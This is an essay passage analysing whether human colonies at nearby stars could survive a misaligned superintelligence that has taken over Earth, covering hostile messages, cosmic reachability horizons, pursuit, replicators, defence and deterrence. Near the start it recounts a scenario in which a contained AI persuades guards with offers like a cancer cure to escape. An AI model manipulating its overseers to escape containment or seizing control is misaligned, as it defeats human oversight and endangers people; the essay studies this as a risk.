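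Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, considered the same danger in messages from aliens. People can print a simple text or picture and study it on paper, so it can harm them only through its meaning. But they need a computer to read a long technical message, and if the sender compressed the data, for instance, the computer has to run the sender's instructions to unpack it. Even TeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, is a full programming language that could carry a virus.

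Isolating the computer would not solve the problem. Hippke and Learned imagine a message that contains an AI, which officials run on a computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, or tells a guard that it can save the guard's dying daughter. They argue that if there is any chance of escape in each period, the AI will eventually get out. A constant 1% chance per year would give it a 63% chance of escaping within a century. The argument is weaker if the officials learn from experience or switch the machine off after a week.

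Despite this, Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read an alien message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. That judgement depends on how likely the sender is to be hostile. It makes sense for a message from unknown aliens, but settlers who fear that a superintelligence has taken over Earth have much more reason to suspect the sender.

The settlers could have their own AI inspect the messages, but *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) argues that this cannot give them certainty. The paper considers a probe whose AI meets a more capable alien program, and concludes that the weaker AI cannot prove the stronger one safe because it cannot predict what the stronger one will do. The colony's AI could still reject messages that looked suspicious or contained code, but the system sending them may have had far more computing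 power to prepare an attack.

Existing rules for alien signals encourage openness. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision of the SETI community's principles for handling a discovery, says that discoverers should report a confirmed signal and any information in it, and that nobody should reply before international consultations. It has no rule for quarantining the content. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) has since ratified an updated version. Publishing everything makes sense for a scientific discovery because others can check the result, but a colony that did the same would spread a hostile message to everyone who could run it.

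### Rendall's reply

Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Ord, offers the settlers a simpler defence, which is not to listen for messages. The advantage over any filter is that a colony without a receiver does not have to judge which messages are safe.

It would be hard to keep everyone in a colony from listening. Rendall admits that some people would probably get around controls on contact, since even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop people from tuning in to foreign radio. A colony would have an easier task at first, because a few hundred people might share one large antenna, which they could take apart. But as the population grew and equipment became cheaper, one curious person could build another. Rendall suggests that some settlements might use superintelligences of their own to keep messages out. Those settlements would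 then depend on having aligned a superintelligence, which Earth had failed to do.

He also suggests that some settlers might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time without it. They would be hard to reach by radio. A commenter on the essay objects that people on another planet probably could not live without technology at least as advanced as today's. That seems right for a world without breathable air.

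None of this stops a probe. Rendall expects defenders to have the advantage against a probe only if they can detect it, and he grants that a settlement that had reverted to pre-modern conditions would lack that advantage. His defences therefore require settlers to watch the sky for probes while ignoring messages from Earth.

### What cutting contact costs

A colony that stops reading messages loses early news of the takeover, but it can still watch for launches and braking burns. With B at ten years and a pursuer travelling at 0.8c, settlers at Proxima who read honest news would have 11 years of warning. Those who only watched for launches would have 1.1 years at best, or eight months if they missed the launch but saw a probe start braking at 1 g.

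The real loss is smaller, because the superintelligence may hide the takeover. If h is the chance that genuine news gets through, a colony that cuts contact loses h × B years of warning on average. With h at 20%, that is two years. If each extra year to prepare raised the colony's chance of survival by one percentage point (an illustrative figure), staying in contact would be worth the risk only when the chance of the superintelligence capturing the colony through a message was below 2%. A slow, open struggle on Earth would raise h and strengthen the case for listening, but the settlers would have to decide in advance, without knowing which kind of takeover to expect.

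The settlers could also compromise by using a simple instrument to record once a day whether an agreed signal from Earth was on or off, and discard everything else. At one bit a day, the record would reach about 4.6 kilobytes in a century, and no computer would have to run any of it. The settlers would notice a takeover that silenced Earth, but a superintelligence could fake the signal more easily than a long conversation with people they knew.

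The telescopes that watch for launches need similar limits. Benford and Benford point out that a civilisation could put a message on a launch beam at little extra cost. A superintelligence could do the same, so the instruments should record only the beam's average brightness and discard any pattern in the signal. Settlers could then keep watching for probes without reading anything the superintelligence sent.

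## Whether anyone could stay out of reach for good

A colony that keeps watch may see a pursuer coming, but it is permanently safe only if the pursuer can never reach it. Sandberg writes that one group can permanently outrun another by settling beyond the other's reachability horizon, and that even a slower group can do this with a large enough head start in distance or time. The idea comes from two earlier works. One of them, *Outrunning the law* by Armstrong and colleagues, concludes that escape would be relatively easy for any reasonably large spacefaring group that can keep enlarging its industry using the resources it reaches. It adds that a rival could prevent escapes by expanding everywhere first.

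The claim about the horizon is correct in the standard model of cosmology. But unless the settlers fly almost exactly as fast as their pursuer, they need a head start of billions of years.

### Expanding space and comoving distance

Galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares them to marks on a stretching rubber band. The expansion is speeding up, and in the standard model the distances between galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. The space between a probe and the galaxy it is flying to therefore keeps growing during the trip. If the galaxy is far enough away, the remaining distance grows faster than the probe can cover it.

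Cosmologists compare such journeys using comoving distance, which is distance measured at the universe's present scale. Two galaxies that are a billion light-years apart today will stay about a billion comoving light-years apart, even after the actual gap has doubled. Light that leaves Earth now can cross at most 16.5 billion comoving light-years, however long it travels. This limit, called the reachability horizon, shrinks by about one light-year a year because a later signal sets out across a larger universe, and about three galaxies become unreachable each year.

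Cosmic expansion does not pull apart anything that gravity holds together, so it will not carry the Milky Way and the other 54 galaxies of the Local Group out of one another's reach. Close encounters will eventually throw some small stars out of the group, and those could drift beyond the horizon, but a pursuer would have more than 450 billion years to reach them first. A colony at Proxima, or anywhere else in this galaxy, therefore can't rely on the horizon for protection. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) gives a distance of about 6 million light-years to NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group. Ord calculates that even the nearest neighbouring groups will stay within reach of the Local Group for about 150 billion years.

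### How far a probe can get

The expansion of space also slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes could travel if they coasted after launch. The table compares those distances with the reach of probes that maintain their launch speed. One parsec is 3.26 light-years.

| Launch speed | Reach when coasting (billion parsecs) | The same in billion light-years | Reach at steady speed (billion parsecs) |
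|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.24 | 4.0 | 2.36 |
| 0.8c | 2.33 | 7.6 | 3.77 |
| 0.99c | 4.09 | 13.3 | 4.66 |
| c | 4.71 | 15.4 | 4.71 |

(The reach of light is 15.4 billion light-years here, and 16.5 billion in Ord's paper, because the two calculations use different measurements of how much matter and dark energy the universe contains.)

In the steady-speed column, a craft that always travels at half the speed of light reaches half as far as light does. It has to refuel along the way to keep up its speed. Sandberg reports that a 0.5c probe that stops to accelerate again every billion years reaches 2.31 billion parsecs, nearly as far as one that holds 0.5c throughout. Even with unlimited time, a craft needs more than 0.01c to get past the Virgo cluster, some 50 million light-years away, according to *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022).

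### The condition for escape

The settlers and the pursuer both start from Earth, and neither can travel beyond its own horizon. To stay out of reach for good, the settlers need a galaxy that they can reach but a pursuer leaving later cannot.

Let R be the horizon distance when the colony ship leaves. At a steady comoving speed v1, the ship eventually gets (v1/c) × R from home. When the pursuer leaves T years later, the horizon has shrunk to R − cT, so the pursuer can get only (v2/c) × (R − cT). The ship escapes if it can go farther:

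v1 × R > v2 × (R − cT)

Dividing both sides by v2 × R gives:

v1/v2 > 1 − cT/R

A steady speed is a fair approximation for craft that travel in many hops and accelerate again at each stop. Olson makes the same assumption for a civilisation spreading from galaxy to galaxy and cites simulations that support it.

With a head start of 100 years, cT is 100 light-years and R is 16.5 billion light-years, so the ship can be at most six parts in a billion slower than the pursuer and still stay out of reach. If the pursuer flies at 0.8c, that is a difference of about 1.5 metres per second, a walking pace. A thousand-year head start would allow a difference of about 15 metres per second.

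Even a ship that meets this condition has to travel for a very long time before it is safe. If the ship and its pursuer both fly at 0.8c and the ship leaves 100 years earlier, it can get 80 comoving light-years farther. At the average density of galaxies, about 150 lie in the shell of space that the ship can reach and the pursuer can't. The ship would arrive at the first of them about 330 billion years from now. Some stars should still be shining then, since the smallest can burn for trillions of years.

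The condition also gives the speed a ship needs to escape any pursuer, even one travelling at the speed of light. With a 100-year head start, the ship would have to maintain a Lorentz factor of about 9,000. If it only coasted, the expansion of the universe would slow it, so it would have to start at about 170 million. Sandberg notes that above 100 million, the cosmic microwave background starts to create particles when it hits the craft, and drag becomes significant.

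### Head starts for slower ships

The formula needs a correction for a head start of billions of years, because the horizon shrinks more slowly in comoving terms as the universe grows. The reach figures give a better estimate. If both launch at the same time and coast, a ship at 0.8c gets 2.33 billion parsecs from home and a pursuer at 0.99c gets 4.09 billion. The ship escapes if the pursuer leaves so late that its reach has fallen to 2.33 billion parsecs, 57% of what it would have been.

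A delay cuts the pursuer's reach by nearly the same fraction as it cuts the horizon, to within about 1% for a 0.99c probe. With Ord's figures for the expansion, the horizon falls to 57% of its present size in about 9.5 billion years. This is close to the result from Ord's table, where a delay of 10 billion years puts about 80% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, leaving a fifth of the volume and so 58% of the radius.

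The next table gives the head start, in billions of years, that would save a ship from a 0.99c pursuer.

| Ship's speed | Both hold their speed | Both coast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 39 | 49 |
| 0.5c | 12 | 20 |
| 0.8c | 3.6 | 9.5 |

If the pursuer refuelled and the 0.8c ship did not, the ship would need a head start of about 12 billion years, and the universe is 13.8 billion years old. Sandberg is right that a slower group can win with a long enough head start, but nobody fleeing a superintelligence on Earth will have one that long.

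A superintelligence would not have to chase an escaping ship if it sent probes in every direction, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest a group might do to prevent escapes. With a 100-year head start, a ship travelling at 0.8c would arrive before 0.99c probes only at stars within about 420 light-years.

A superintelligence might have no reason to expand all the way to its horizon. Olson considers one that cares only about its home region and gathers resources elsewhere to use at home or to defend it. Beyond about half the horizon distance, roughly 8 billion light-years for probes at 0.99c, a new colony could never send even a signal home, so expanding there would gain the superintelligence nothing. Settlers that far away could not return to threaten it either. But to get there, they would have to cross billions of light-years of territory that it did want. Olson adds that expansion would continue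 to the horizon if each new colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy.

### Whether the horizon will last

The horizon exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Dark energy, the unknown energy behind the acceleration, has a constant density in the standard model. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) states that a horizon requires the expansion to become at least exponential. Ord allows for somewhat weaker acceleration, as long as it never ends. If the acceleration ends, a probe can eventually pass any number of galaxies, and a pursuer that holds a higher speed will catch any slower ship.

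Observations now give some reason to doubt that dark energy is constant. According to *ΛCDM* (2025), data from DESI, a survey that has measured more than 20 million galaxies, show evidence of change at three to four standard deviations when combined with other data. Physicists usually want five before announcing a discovery. The final results of another galaxy survey, which took 20 years, also do not quite fit the standard model, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

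In *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026), Tasinato fits the data with a model in which dark energy gradually thins out like ordinary matter. In that model, the universe's expansion stops accelerating in the distant future, so no permanent horizon forms. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues tested a different model in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (2025) and found a 93.8% preference for a future that could end in collapse. A collapse would bring every refuge back within reach, but Schilling calls collapse a remote possibility in *Dark energy could be fading* (2026).

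*Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reports that astronomers are relieved the acceleration has not already stopped. But a ship that needs 330 billion years to reach safety depends on what dark energy does in the far future. Both these models and the standard model extrapolate far beyond the data.

### Two craft at the same speed

Sandberg points out that if gas, dust and engineering impose the same speed limit on everyone, and both sides reach it, neither has a speed advantage and a launch becomes partly a gamble that the other side's craft will fail on the way. The pursuer has better odds because it can send spare craft.

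A ship that never stops stays ahead of a coasting pursuer launched later at the same speed. The expansion of the universe slows the ship a little before the pursuer leaves, so the pursuer starts out very slightly faster than the ship is then moving. At 0.8c with a 100-year head start, the gap shrinks from 80 comoving light-years to 46 but never closes.

Once the ship stops, the pursuer arrives after a delay equal to the ship's head start, whether the ship has travelled ten light-years or a hundred thousand. The delay grows only over cosmic distances. If the settlers stop in about 11 billion years, when the distances between galaxies will have doubled, a 100-year head start gives them 200 years. They could also stop for a while and then move on, but each year they spend at a star shortens their lead by a year. If they had a 50-year head start and needed 40 years to build a new launcher and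 fuel supply, they could make only one such stop.

A ship designed never to stop needs no brakes, so it could fly faster than one bound for a planet, but a projectile sent to destroy it would have the same advantage.

Losing material would be a bigger obstacle to permanent flight than running out of energy. If each of 500 people used 10 kilowatts, a perfectly efficient fusion reactor would burn about half a kilogram of fuel a year, or under 500 tonnes in a million years. But a 25,000-tonne ship that lost one kilogram a day through leaks and wear would be gone in about 68,000 years. At 0.8c, it would have travelled about 91,000 light-years by then, roughly the width of the Milky Way. To last longer, it would have to recycle almost perfectly or take in new matter, and its passengers' descendants could never settle anywhere.

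The settlers might instead try to disappear. Turning a 0.1c ship by one degree requires a sideways velocity change of about 520 kilometres per second, for which a Daedalus-type engine would burn around 5% of the ship's mass. A century later, the ship would be 11,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from its original path. This might defeat a pursuer that had lost track of the ship, but anyone watching would see the bright burn and know that the ship had turned.

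### Speeding up on the way

In the equal-speed case, even a small gain in the pursuer's speed eventually lets it catch the ship. If the ship flies at 0.99c with a 100-year head start and the pursuer flies at 0.999c, the pursuer catches it after 11,000 years. Flying at 0.999c takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy as flying at 0.99c. A pursuer launched at 0.99c could get that energy by stopping for 40 years at a star to build a launcher. It would then leave at 0.999c and catch the ship about 15,000 years later.

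*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that probes should gather resources and copy themselves in flight. Minds on board could keep doing research and might find a way to raise the probes' speed from 0.99c to 0.999c. A commenter replies that a probe has to bring any material it collects up to its own speed, which takes a great deal of energy. The commenter also thinks a straight flight at 0.99c would beat a zigzag between stars at 0.999c, which is true if the detours add more than 0.9% to the distance.

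A ramjet scoops up hydrogen, fuses it and expels it backwards, so it doesn't have to carry the gas with it. But the incoming gas slows the craft, so to speed up, the engine has to expel the gas faster than it arrived. Even if the engine fused every atom and wasted no energy, the gas would leave with only about 2% more momentum than it brought at 0.5c, 0.4% more at 0.8c and 0.014% more at 0.99c. If the engine's losses exceeded that gain, it would slow the craft. There is also very little gas between galaxies. At the average density of ordinary matter, a craft would meet about four grams per square metre of its front in a billion light-years.

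Refuelling at stars is therefore the more plausible way to gain speed. The settlers could do it too, but they would lose part of their lead. The forum post suggests that craft in front would have an advantage because they would throw used matter backwards, leaving it harder for later craft to exploit. But a pursuer could avoid the depleted region by taking a slightly different route.

### Who could make the flight

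A trip to NGC 300 at a steady 0.8c takes 7.5 million years on Earth and 4.5 million on board. A living crew would need a society and an ecosystem that lasted many times longer than our species has existed. Ord considers intergalactic journeys particularly difficult for biological humans. Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, adds that people can tolerate only gentle acceleration and that a ship in an expanding universe needs continued thrust to maintain its speed.

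Frozen embryos would need no food or company, but they cannot repair radiation damage while frozen. If their shield let through 0.1 rem a year, less than half the natural background on Earth, they would accumulate 1,000 rem in 10,000 years. That dose would kill an adult, and the ship would still be inside the Milky Way. Embryos might survive a flight to a nearby star, but intergalactic travel would require near-perfect shielding.

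Stored information is very durable because machines can keep several copies and correct errors. Olson expects an intergalactic civilisation to send the information needed to rebuild bodies or minds at the destination. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain take up 100 terabytes. At the density of DNA, a gram could hold about a million such records. Armstrong and Sandberg also argue that cargo that can lie inert on a trip between stars could probably do so on a trip between galaxies. Nobody can yet copy a human mind into storage or run one from a stored copy, though settlers could send genetic data and have machines raise children from it.

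A ship carrying only data could weigh as little as a pursuer and use the same kind of launcher, so it has the best chance of matching the pursuer's speed. But it would need a replicator to build bodies or computers for its passengers on arrival. If it stopped anywhere in the Milky Way, those passengers would have only T years before the pursuer reached them.

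## How large a lead would protect a settled colony

If a pursuer will eventually reach a colony, the settlers have only their lead at arrival (L) to prepare. To defend themselves, they would have to search their planetary system for probes, shoot them down and replace whatever they lost. That takes specialists, mines and factories, so their chances depend on how fast the colony grows.

### How fast a colony grows

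If a population grows steadily at a rate g, the time it takes to go from N₀ people to N is:

years = ln(N / N₀) / g

A colony of 1,000 people growing by 2% a year reaches a million after 345 years and ten billion after about 800.

| Founders | Annual growth | Years to a million | Years to ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 691 | 1,612 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 345 | 806 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 230 | 537 |
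| 10,000 | 2% | 230 | 691 |

Growth of 2% a year is already ambitious, since it is close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown, in the 1960s. Korhonen (2013) is more hopeful, claiming in *MAD with aliens?* that 5,000 survivors of an attack, growing by 1% a year, could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. But at 1% that would take about 1,400 years, and 700 years fits a growth rate of 2%.

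Machines could multiply much faster than people. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, machines that take five years to turn rock into working solar collectors dismantle Mercury in 31 years. A colony with such machines could remake a planet within decades, while its population was still below 2,000. The work might take longer around a dim star. Proxima gives off about a six-hundredth as much light as the Sun, so the collectors would have to orbit within 2.4 million kilometres of it to get light as strong as Mercury gets from the Sun.

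### The head start this requires

Rearranging the formula for the lead at arrival gives the head start (T) that settlers need:

T = L + D/v1 − D/v2

The next table gives T in years for a ship travelling at 0.1c and a pursuer at 0.99c.

| What the colony achieves first | Lead needed | T at 10 light-years | T at 100 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated industry on a planetary scale | 31 | 121 | 930 |
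| A million people | 345 | 435 | 1,244 |
| Ten billion people | 806 | 896 | 1,705 |

Advanced automation cuts the head start the nearer colony needs by 314 years, or almost three-quarters. The reduction is the same for a colony 100 light-years away, but the ship still needs a thousand years to get there. If the pursuer travelled at 0.5c, each required head start would be shorter by about a year per light-year of distance.

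Even the smallest of these head starts is long. On Heller's trend, a ship leaves in 2191 at 0.2c. If the superintelligence spent ten years building up after its takeover, people would have to keep control of Earth until 2252 for an automated colony 10 light-years away to get its 31 years. If the colony instead relied on population growth to reach a million people, they would have to keep control until 2566.

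### After the replicator lands

A population of ten billion might not be enough to protect a colony. By assumption, the superintelligence has already taken Earth from more than eight billion people, who had the largest industry in human history. But a system that people had built into their economy might find it easier to take over from inside than to invade starting with a 30-gram replicator on an asteroid. The settlers could win by finding the replicator while it was still small.

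Suppose the colony has 100 tonnes of equipment per person, an illustrative figure, and that its industry grows by 2% a year along with its population, doubling every 35 years. If the replicator's industry doubles every d years, it outweighs the colony's after:

years = log₂(M / m) / (1/d − 1/35)

Here M is the mass of the colony's equipment at the landing, m is the replicator's mass, 30 grams, and log₂(M/m) is the number of doublings from m to M.

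| Colony at the landing | Replicator doubles every month | Every 8 months | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 2.6 years | 21 years | 185 years |
| 1 million people | 3.5 years | 28 years | 243 years |
| 10 billion people | 4.6 years | 37 years | 321 years |

The colony takes 345 years to grow from a thousand people to a million. This growth delays the replicator by seven years if the replicator doubles every eight months, or by ten months if it doubles monthly. Even a colony of a thousand people would stay ahead indefinitely if its industry doubled as fast as the replicator's and neither side ran short of material.

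Mass is a crude measure of strength. A replicator could win long before it outweighs the colony by releasing an engineered disease or taking over the colony's computers. The settlers could destroy it at any point, but a young replicator is very hard to find. If it doubles every eight months, it takes ten years to reach one tonne. A telescope like the James Webb could detect the original 30 grams from perhaps nine million kilometres, so watching a region as wide as Neptune's orbit would take hundreds of millions of such telescopes. A replicator that doubles monthly would go from one tonne to outweighing the colony of 1,000 in less than a year and a half.

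### The case for the defenders

In 2026 Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two galaxies, each controlled by a technologically mature civilisation. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage. A laser gives no warning, but it cannot change course, and its target may have moved since the attacker last saw it. Projectiles can steer, but the defender only has to push them slightly off course. Invaders that brake reveal themselves, and then face an enemy with all its industry nearby.

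An attacker at the Sun firing a laser at a colony 10 light-years away would be aiming with information 20 years out of date by the time the beam arrived. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those 20 years, it would be 630,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, farther than the Moon is from Earth. A planet cannot dodge like this, so the settlers would be safer in many small habitats on changing orbits.

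Deflecting a projectile is harder for a colony than for a galaxy. If settlers spotted a one-kilogram projectile at 0.99c when it was 100 times as far away as the Earth is from the Sun, they would have eight minutes before impact, and their laser beam would take half that time to reach it. To make it miss an Earth-sized planet, they would have to give it a sideways speed of 25 kilometres per second. Using light pressure alone, that takes as much energy as 13 kilotons of TNT, delivered from one side to something perhaps a few centimetres wide. This is only a ten-thousandth of the projectile's energy, so Wiblin is right that deflection takes less energy than attack, but a young colony would have nothing that could deliver it.

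Dust looks like a more practical defence. Wiblin suggests seeding it along the likely lines of attack. At 0.99c, a collision with a grain 5 micrometres in radius would release enough energy to destroy an unshielded five-kilogram probe. About 125,000 tonnes of such grains, spread over a disc 100,000 kilometres across, would put an average of one in the path of a probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre. That much dust would hit 63% of such probes, and three times as much would hit 95%. The cloud would have to be far enough out for the wreckage to miss the planet, and the settlers would have to keep replacing the dust as it drifted away. Covering every direction at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take 4.5 trillion tonnes. Automated mines might supply the smaller cloud within a few years, but a thousand people with hand-built equipment could not.

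Other arguments rely on an attack being unprofitable. Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are inviolable because an owner able to turn matter into energy could waste them before an attacker took them. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), a paper in economic theory, reaches a similar result without deliberate destruction. In its model of an invasion, both sides spend resources on military effort, the side with the greater effort wins, and the attacker's effort reduces the territory's value. If each unit of effort destroys as much value as the attacker spends on it, the effort at which a winning attacker breaks even is at most half what it would be if fighting caused no damage.

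A new colony of refugees could not carry out Sandberg's threat. The premise fits two mature civilisations much better. Blowing an Earth-sized planet apart takes about 10^32 joules, or 200 billion years of world energy production at the 2007 rate. Settlers could wreck their own mines and habitats instead, but a replicator can use the rubble.

Attacking a colony also takes very little energy. Launching one fusion probe at 0.8c takes as much energy as Proxima gives off in a few thousandths of a second. A machine that could gain a whole planetary system by launching a few probes would have a strong reason to invade. Wiblin remarks that even a machine that wanted only to make paperclips would get more of them by staying in its own galaxy than by invading another, but that reasoning holds for a neighbour that is equally strong.

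### Deterrence

Korhonen studies whether the fear of retaliation could prevent an attack between stars, and says that the argument applies to colonies and home worlds as well as to aliens. To escape punishment, an attacker has to identify every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and avoid provoking anyone else:

chance of punishment = 1 − (P_identified × P_hit × P_destroyed × P_no others)

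If an attacker must meet four independent conditions to escape punishment and is 95% sure of each, it faces a 19% chance of punishment. At 90% each, the chance is 34%. Survivors in remote habitats could rebuild and take revenge centuries later, and other colonies might witness the attack.

Retaliation must also threaten enough damage to deter an attack, which Korhonen estimates from Cold War debates at between 1% and 10% of everything the attacker has. One tonne arriving at 0.1c releases about 107 megatons, which would be a catastrophe for a civilisation living on one planet but would do very little damage to a superintelligence with billions of machines spread around the Sun. The settlers would need an industry on the same scale before they could threaten even 1% of that, and building one might give the superintelligence a new security reason to attack. Korhonen points out that destroying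 a victim that can never be a threat brings no gain in security.

The superintelligence might also hesitate because it cannot be sure who else is watching. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) reports that ten of sixteen earlier treatments of first strikes assume all parties are known. Dam drops that assumption and calculates the highest probability of intervention by an unseen party at which a strike is still justified under every belief about what that party would do. In an example with a neighbour known to be hostile, the limit is 44.5% over two later rounds of the game, 39.8% over six and 3.9% over two hundred. A superintelligence that planned for the long term therefore could not justify a strike by considering the colony alone.

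This gives the settlers little protection, because an unseen party might punish restraint as easily as aggression, and Dam says the results are not a recommendation for any course of action. The results also describe an attacker that wants to survive as long as possible. A separate part of the model covers an attacker that values destruction more than its own survival.

### Why the attacker may still win

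Sandberg makes an exception to the inviolability premise for invaders with goals other than resources, and Wiblin makes a similar one for attackers with an ideological motive. Even without hating the settlers, a superintelligence might want to prevent them from ever building a rival superintelligence, and ruining the planet would serve that goal.

Jordan Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that no defence would hold at the limits of technology. Stone cannot conceive of a defence against a self-replicating probe that observes the defences and redesigns itself to beat them, and he gives vacuum decay as the clearest example of an unstoppable weapon. In the footnotes, he calls his position a minority view among the people he has discussed it with. He also allows that defenders may have the advantage in a star system until its inhabitants can use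 all of their star's energy output.

In a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone has moved towards the view that basic physics probably favours defence, and that self-replicating spacecraft may be easy to stop unless someone releases them into uninhabited space where they can grow. That exception is a serious problem for a colony, because a thousand settlers leave nearly all of their own planetary system uninhabited, and the neighbouring stars are empty too. Even if the colony stopped a lone probe that arrived first, a replicator that reached a star five light-years away and spent 40 years building could attack with millions of probes about 45 years after landing there.

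The interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age* suggests that whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on scale. Around a single planet, everything is within easy reach of lasers and missiles. Spreading out protects the defender until better interstellar travel makes each planetary system easy to reach. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe keeps the sides apart. A colony in one system, facing an enemy that has mastered interstellar travel, is at one of the scales less favourable to defenders.

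The gap in knowledge would probably hurt the settlers more than the gap in numbers. They leave with the science of their time and have a thousand people to advance it, while a superintelligence might make three centuries of progress in a ten-year build-up. The settlers do have one advantage, which is that the attacker's information about them is old. A 0.99c probe sent to a colony 10 light-years away is launched using 10-year-old information and takes about 10 years to arrive, so the colony has about 20 years to change. Korhonen warns that an attacking force could find itself outclassed after such a delay. However, a colony growing by 2% a year would grow by only about half in 20 years. If its industry doubled every year, it would be about a million times larger, and the attacker could badly misjudge it.

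### Hiding

Settlers who cannot fight might try to hide. Choosing an obscure star would not help much, since a superintelligence would have enough resources to send a probe to each of the roughly 17,000 planetary systems within 100 light-years. They would do better to hide in a small part of a system, such as its outer cloud of comets.

Dam points out that anything capable of acting takes up space and is warmer than absolute zero, so others can in principle detect it. A thousand people using 10 kilowatts each give off 10 megawatts of heat. To radiate this at 30 kelvins, about the temperature of a comet at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, they would have to spread it over the surface of a body eight kilometres wide. A million people would need one about 260 kilometres wide. The colony can therefore stay hidden only by staying too small to defend itself.

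A patient search might find even a small colony. Stone quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who feared that predators could map and track all of the roughly 100 billion comets around the Sun. If a replicator built a billion scouts, each would have about 100 comets to inspect. Hiding works best against a superintelligence that does not know about the settlers or has little interest in them, but Earth's records would probably reveal at least that a ship had left.

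### Founding many colonies

A long lead would let the first colony found others. Suppose each colony builds up automated industry for 31 years and then sends a ship to a star five light-years away at 0.1c. The number of colonies doubles every 81 years and reaches a thousand after about 810 years. If each colony had to grow from a thousand people to a million before sending its ship, reaching a thousand colonies would take 3,950 years.

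Having many colonies helps if their fates are independent. With a 5% chance of survival each, 45 colonies would have a 90% chance that at least one survived. But all the colonies would face the same superintelligence, and their defences would probably be similar. Once it had learned how to defeat one colony, it could send the method to its other probes at the speed of light. If there were a 95% chance that its first successful method worked everywhere, even a thousand colonies would have at most a 5% chance of leaving a survivor.

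More colonies also mean more places where a catastrophe could start and spread across the galaxy, as Toby Ord warns in a passage quoted in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*. If each of a thousand colonies had a 0.1% chance per century of building its own misaligned superintelligence, there would be a 63% chance each century that at least one did.

### Moving on when warned

The settlers could also keep a ship ready and leave when they saw the pursuer's launch, but a much faster probe could still reach their destination first. If the colony is 10 light-years from Earth, the settlers see the launch 10 years after it happens. If they then flew to a star five light-years farther out at 0.1c, they would arrive 60 years after the launch. A 0.99c probe sent there directly from Earth would arrive about 45 years before them.

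Settlers have to leave long before any warning to reach the second star first. If they took 100 years to reach the first star, 40 to build a new ship and 50 to reach the second, they would need a head start of 175 years. Flying straight to the second star would need a head start of only 135. Moving on therefore makes sense mainly for settlers who have to stop for supplies, or who learn of a takeover decades before the launch. Stone thinks the first settlers probably would not plan to move on as soon as possible.

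The table compares these strategies for a first colony 10 light-years away, again with a 0.1c ship and a 0.99c pursuer. It assumes that hidden habitats take 20 years to build.

| Strategy | Lead at the first colony (years) | Head start (years) | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide in cold habitats | 20 | 110 | Waste heat or a thorough search reveals them |
| Build automated industry | 31 | 121 | The attacker has better technology and sends more probes |
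| Move on once | 85 | 175 | Another probe follows to the new star |
| Grow to a million people | 345 | 435 | A fast replicator outgrows them within decades |
| Found a thousand automated colonies | 810 | 900 | One method of attack works on all of them |

### Capability or years

A lead in capability helps the settlers more than a lead in years, because the benefit of extra years depends on how fast the colony can grow. In 50 years, a colony growing by 2% a year becomes 2.7 times larger. If its industry doubles every five years, it becomes about a thousand times larger, and if it doubles every year, the colony runs out of material long before the 50 years are over. Settlers should therefore delay their departure if waiting lets them take much better machines, provided they still get away before the takeover and the AI running those machines is well aligned.

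The argument is weakest if technology has a ceiling that both sides can reach. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) discusses this problem for AI systems on Earth. Near a ceiling, the leader has little or no performance advantage, so the outcome depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. If it favours defence, a colony at the ceiling could use every extra year to build more telescopes, lasers and habitats, so a long lead would matter a great deal. If it favours attack, even superior capability might not save the colony. The paper gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed.
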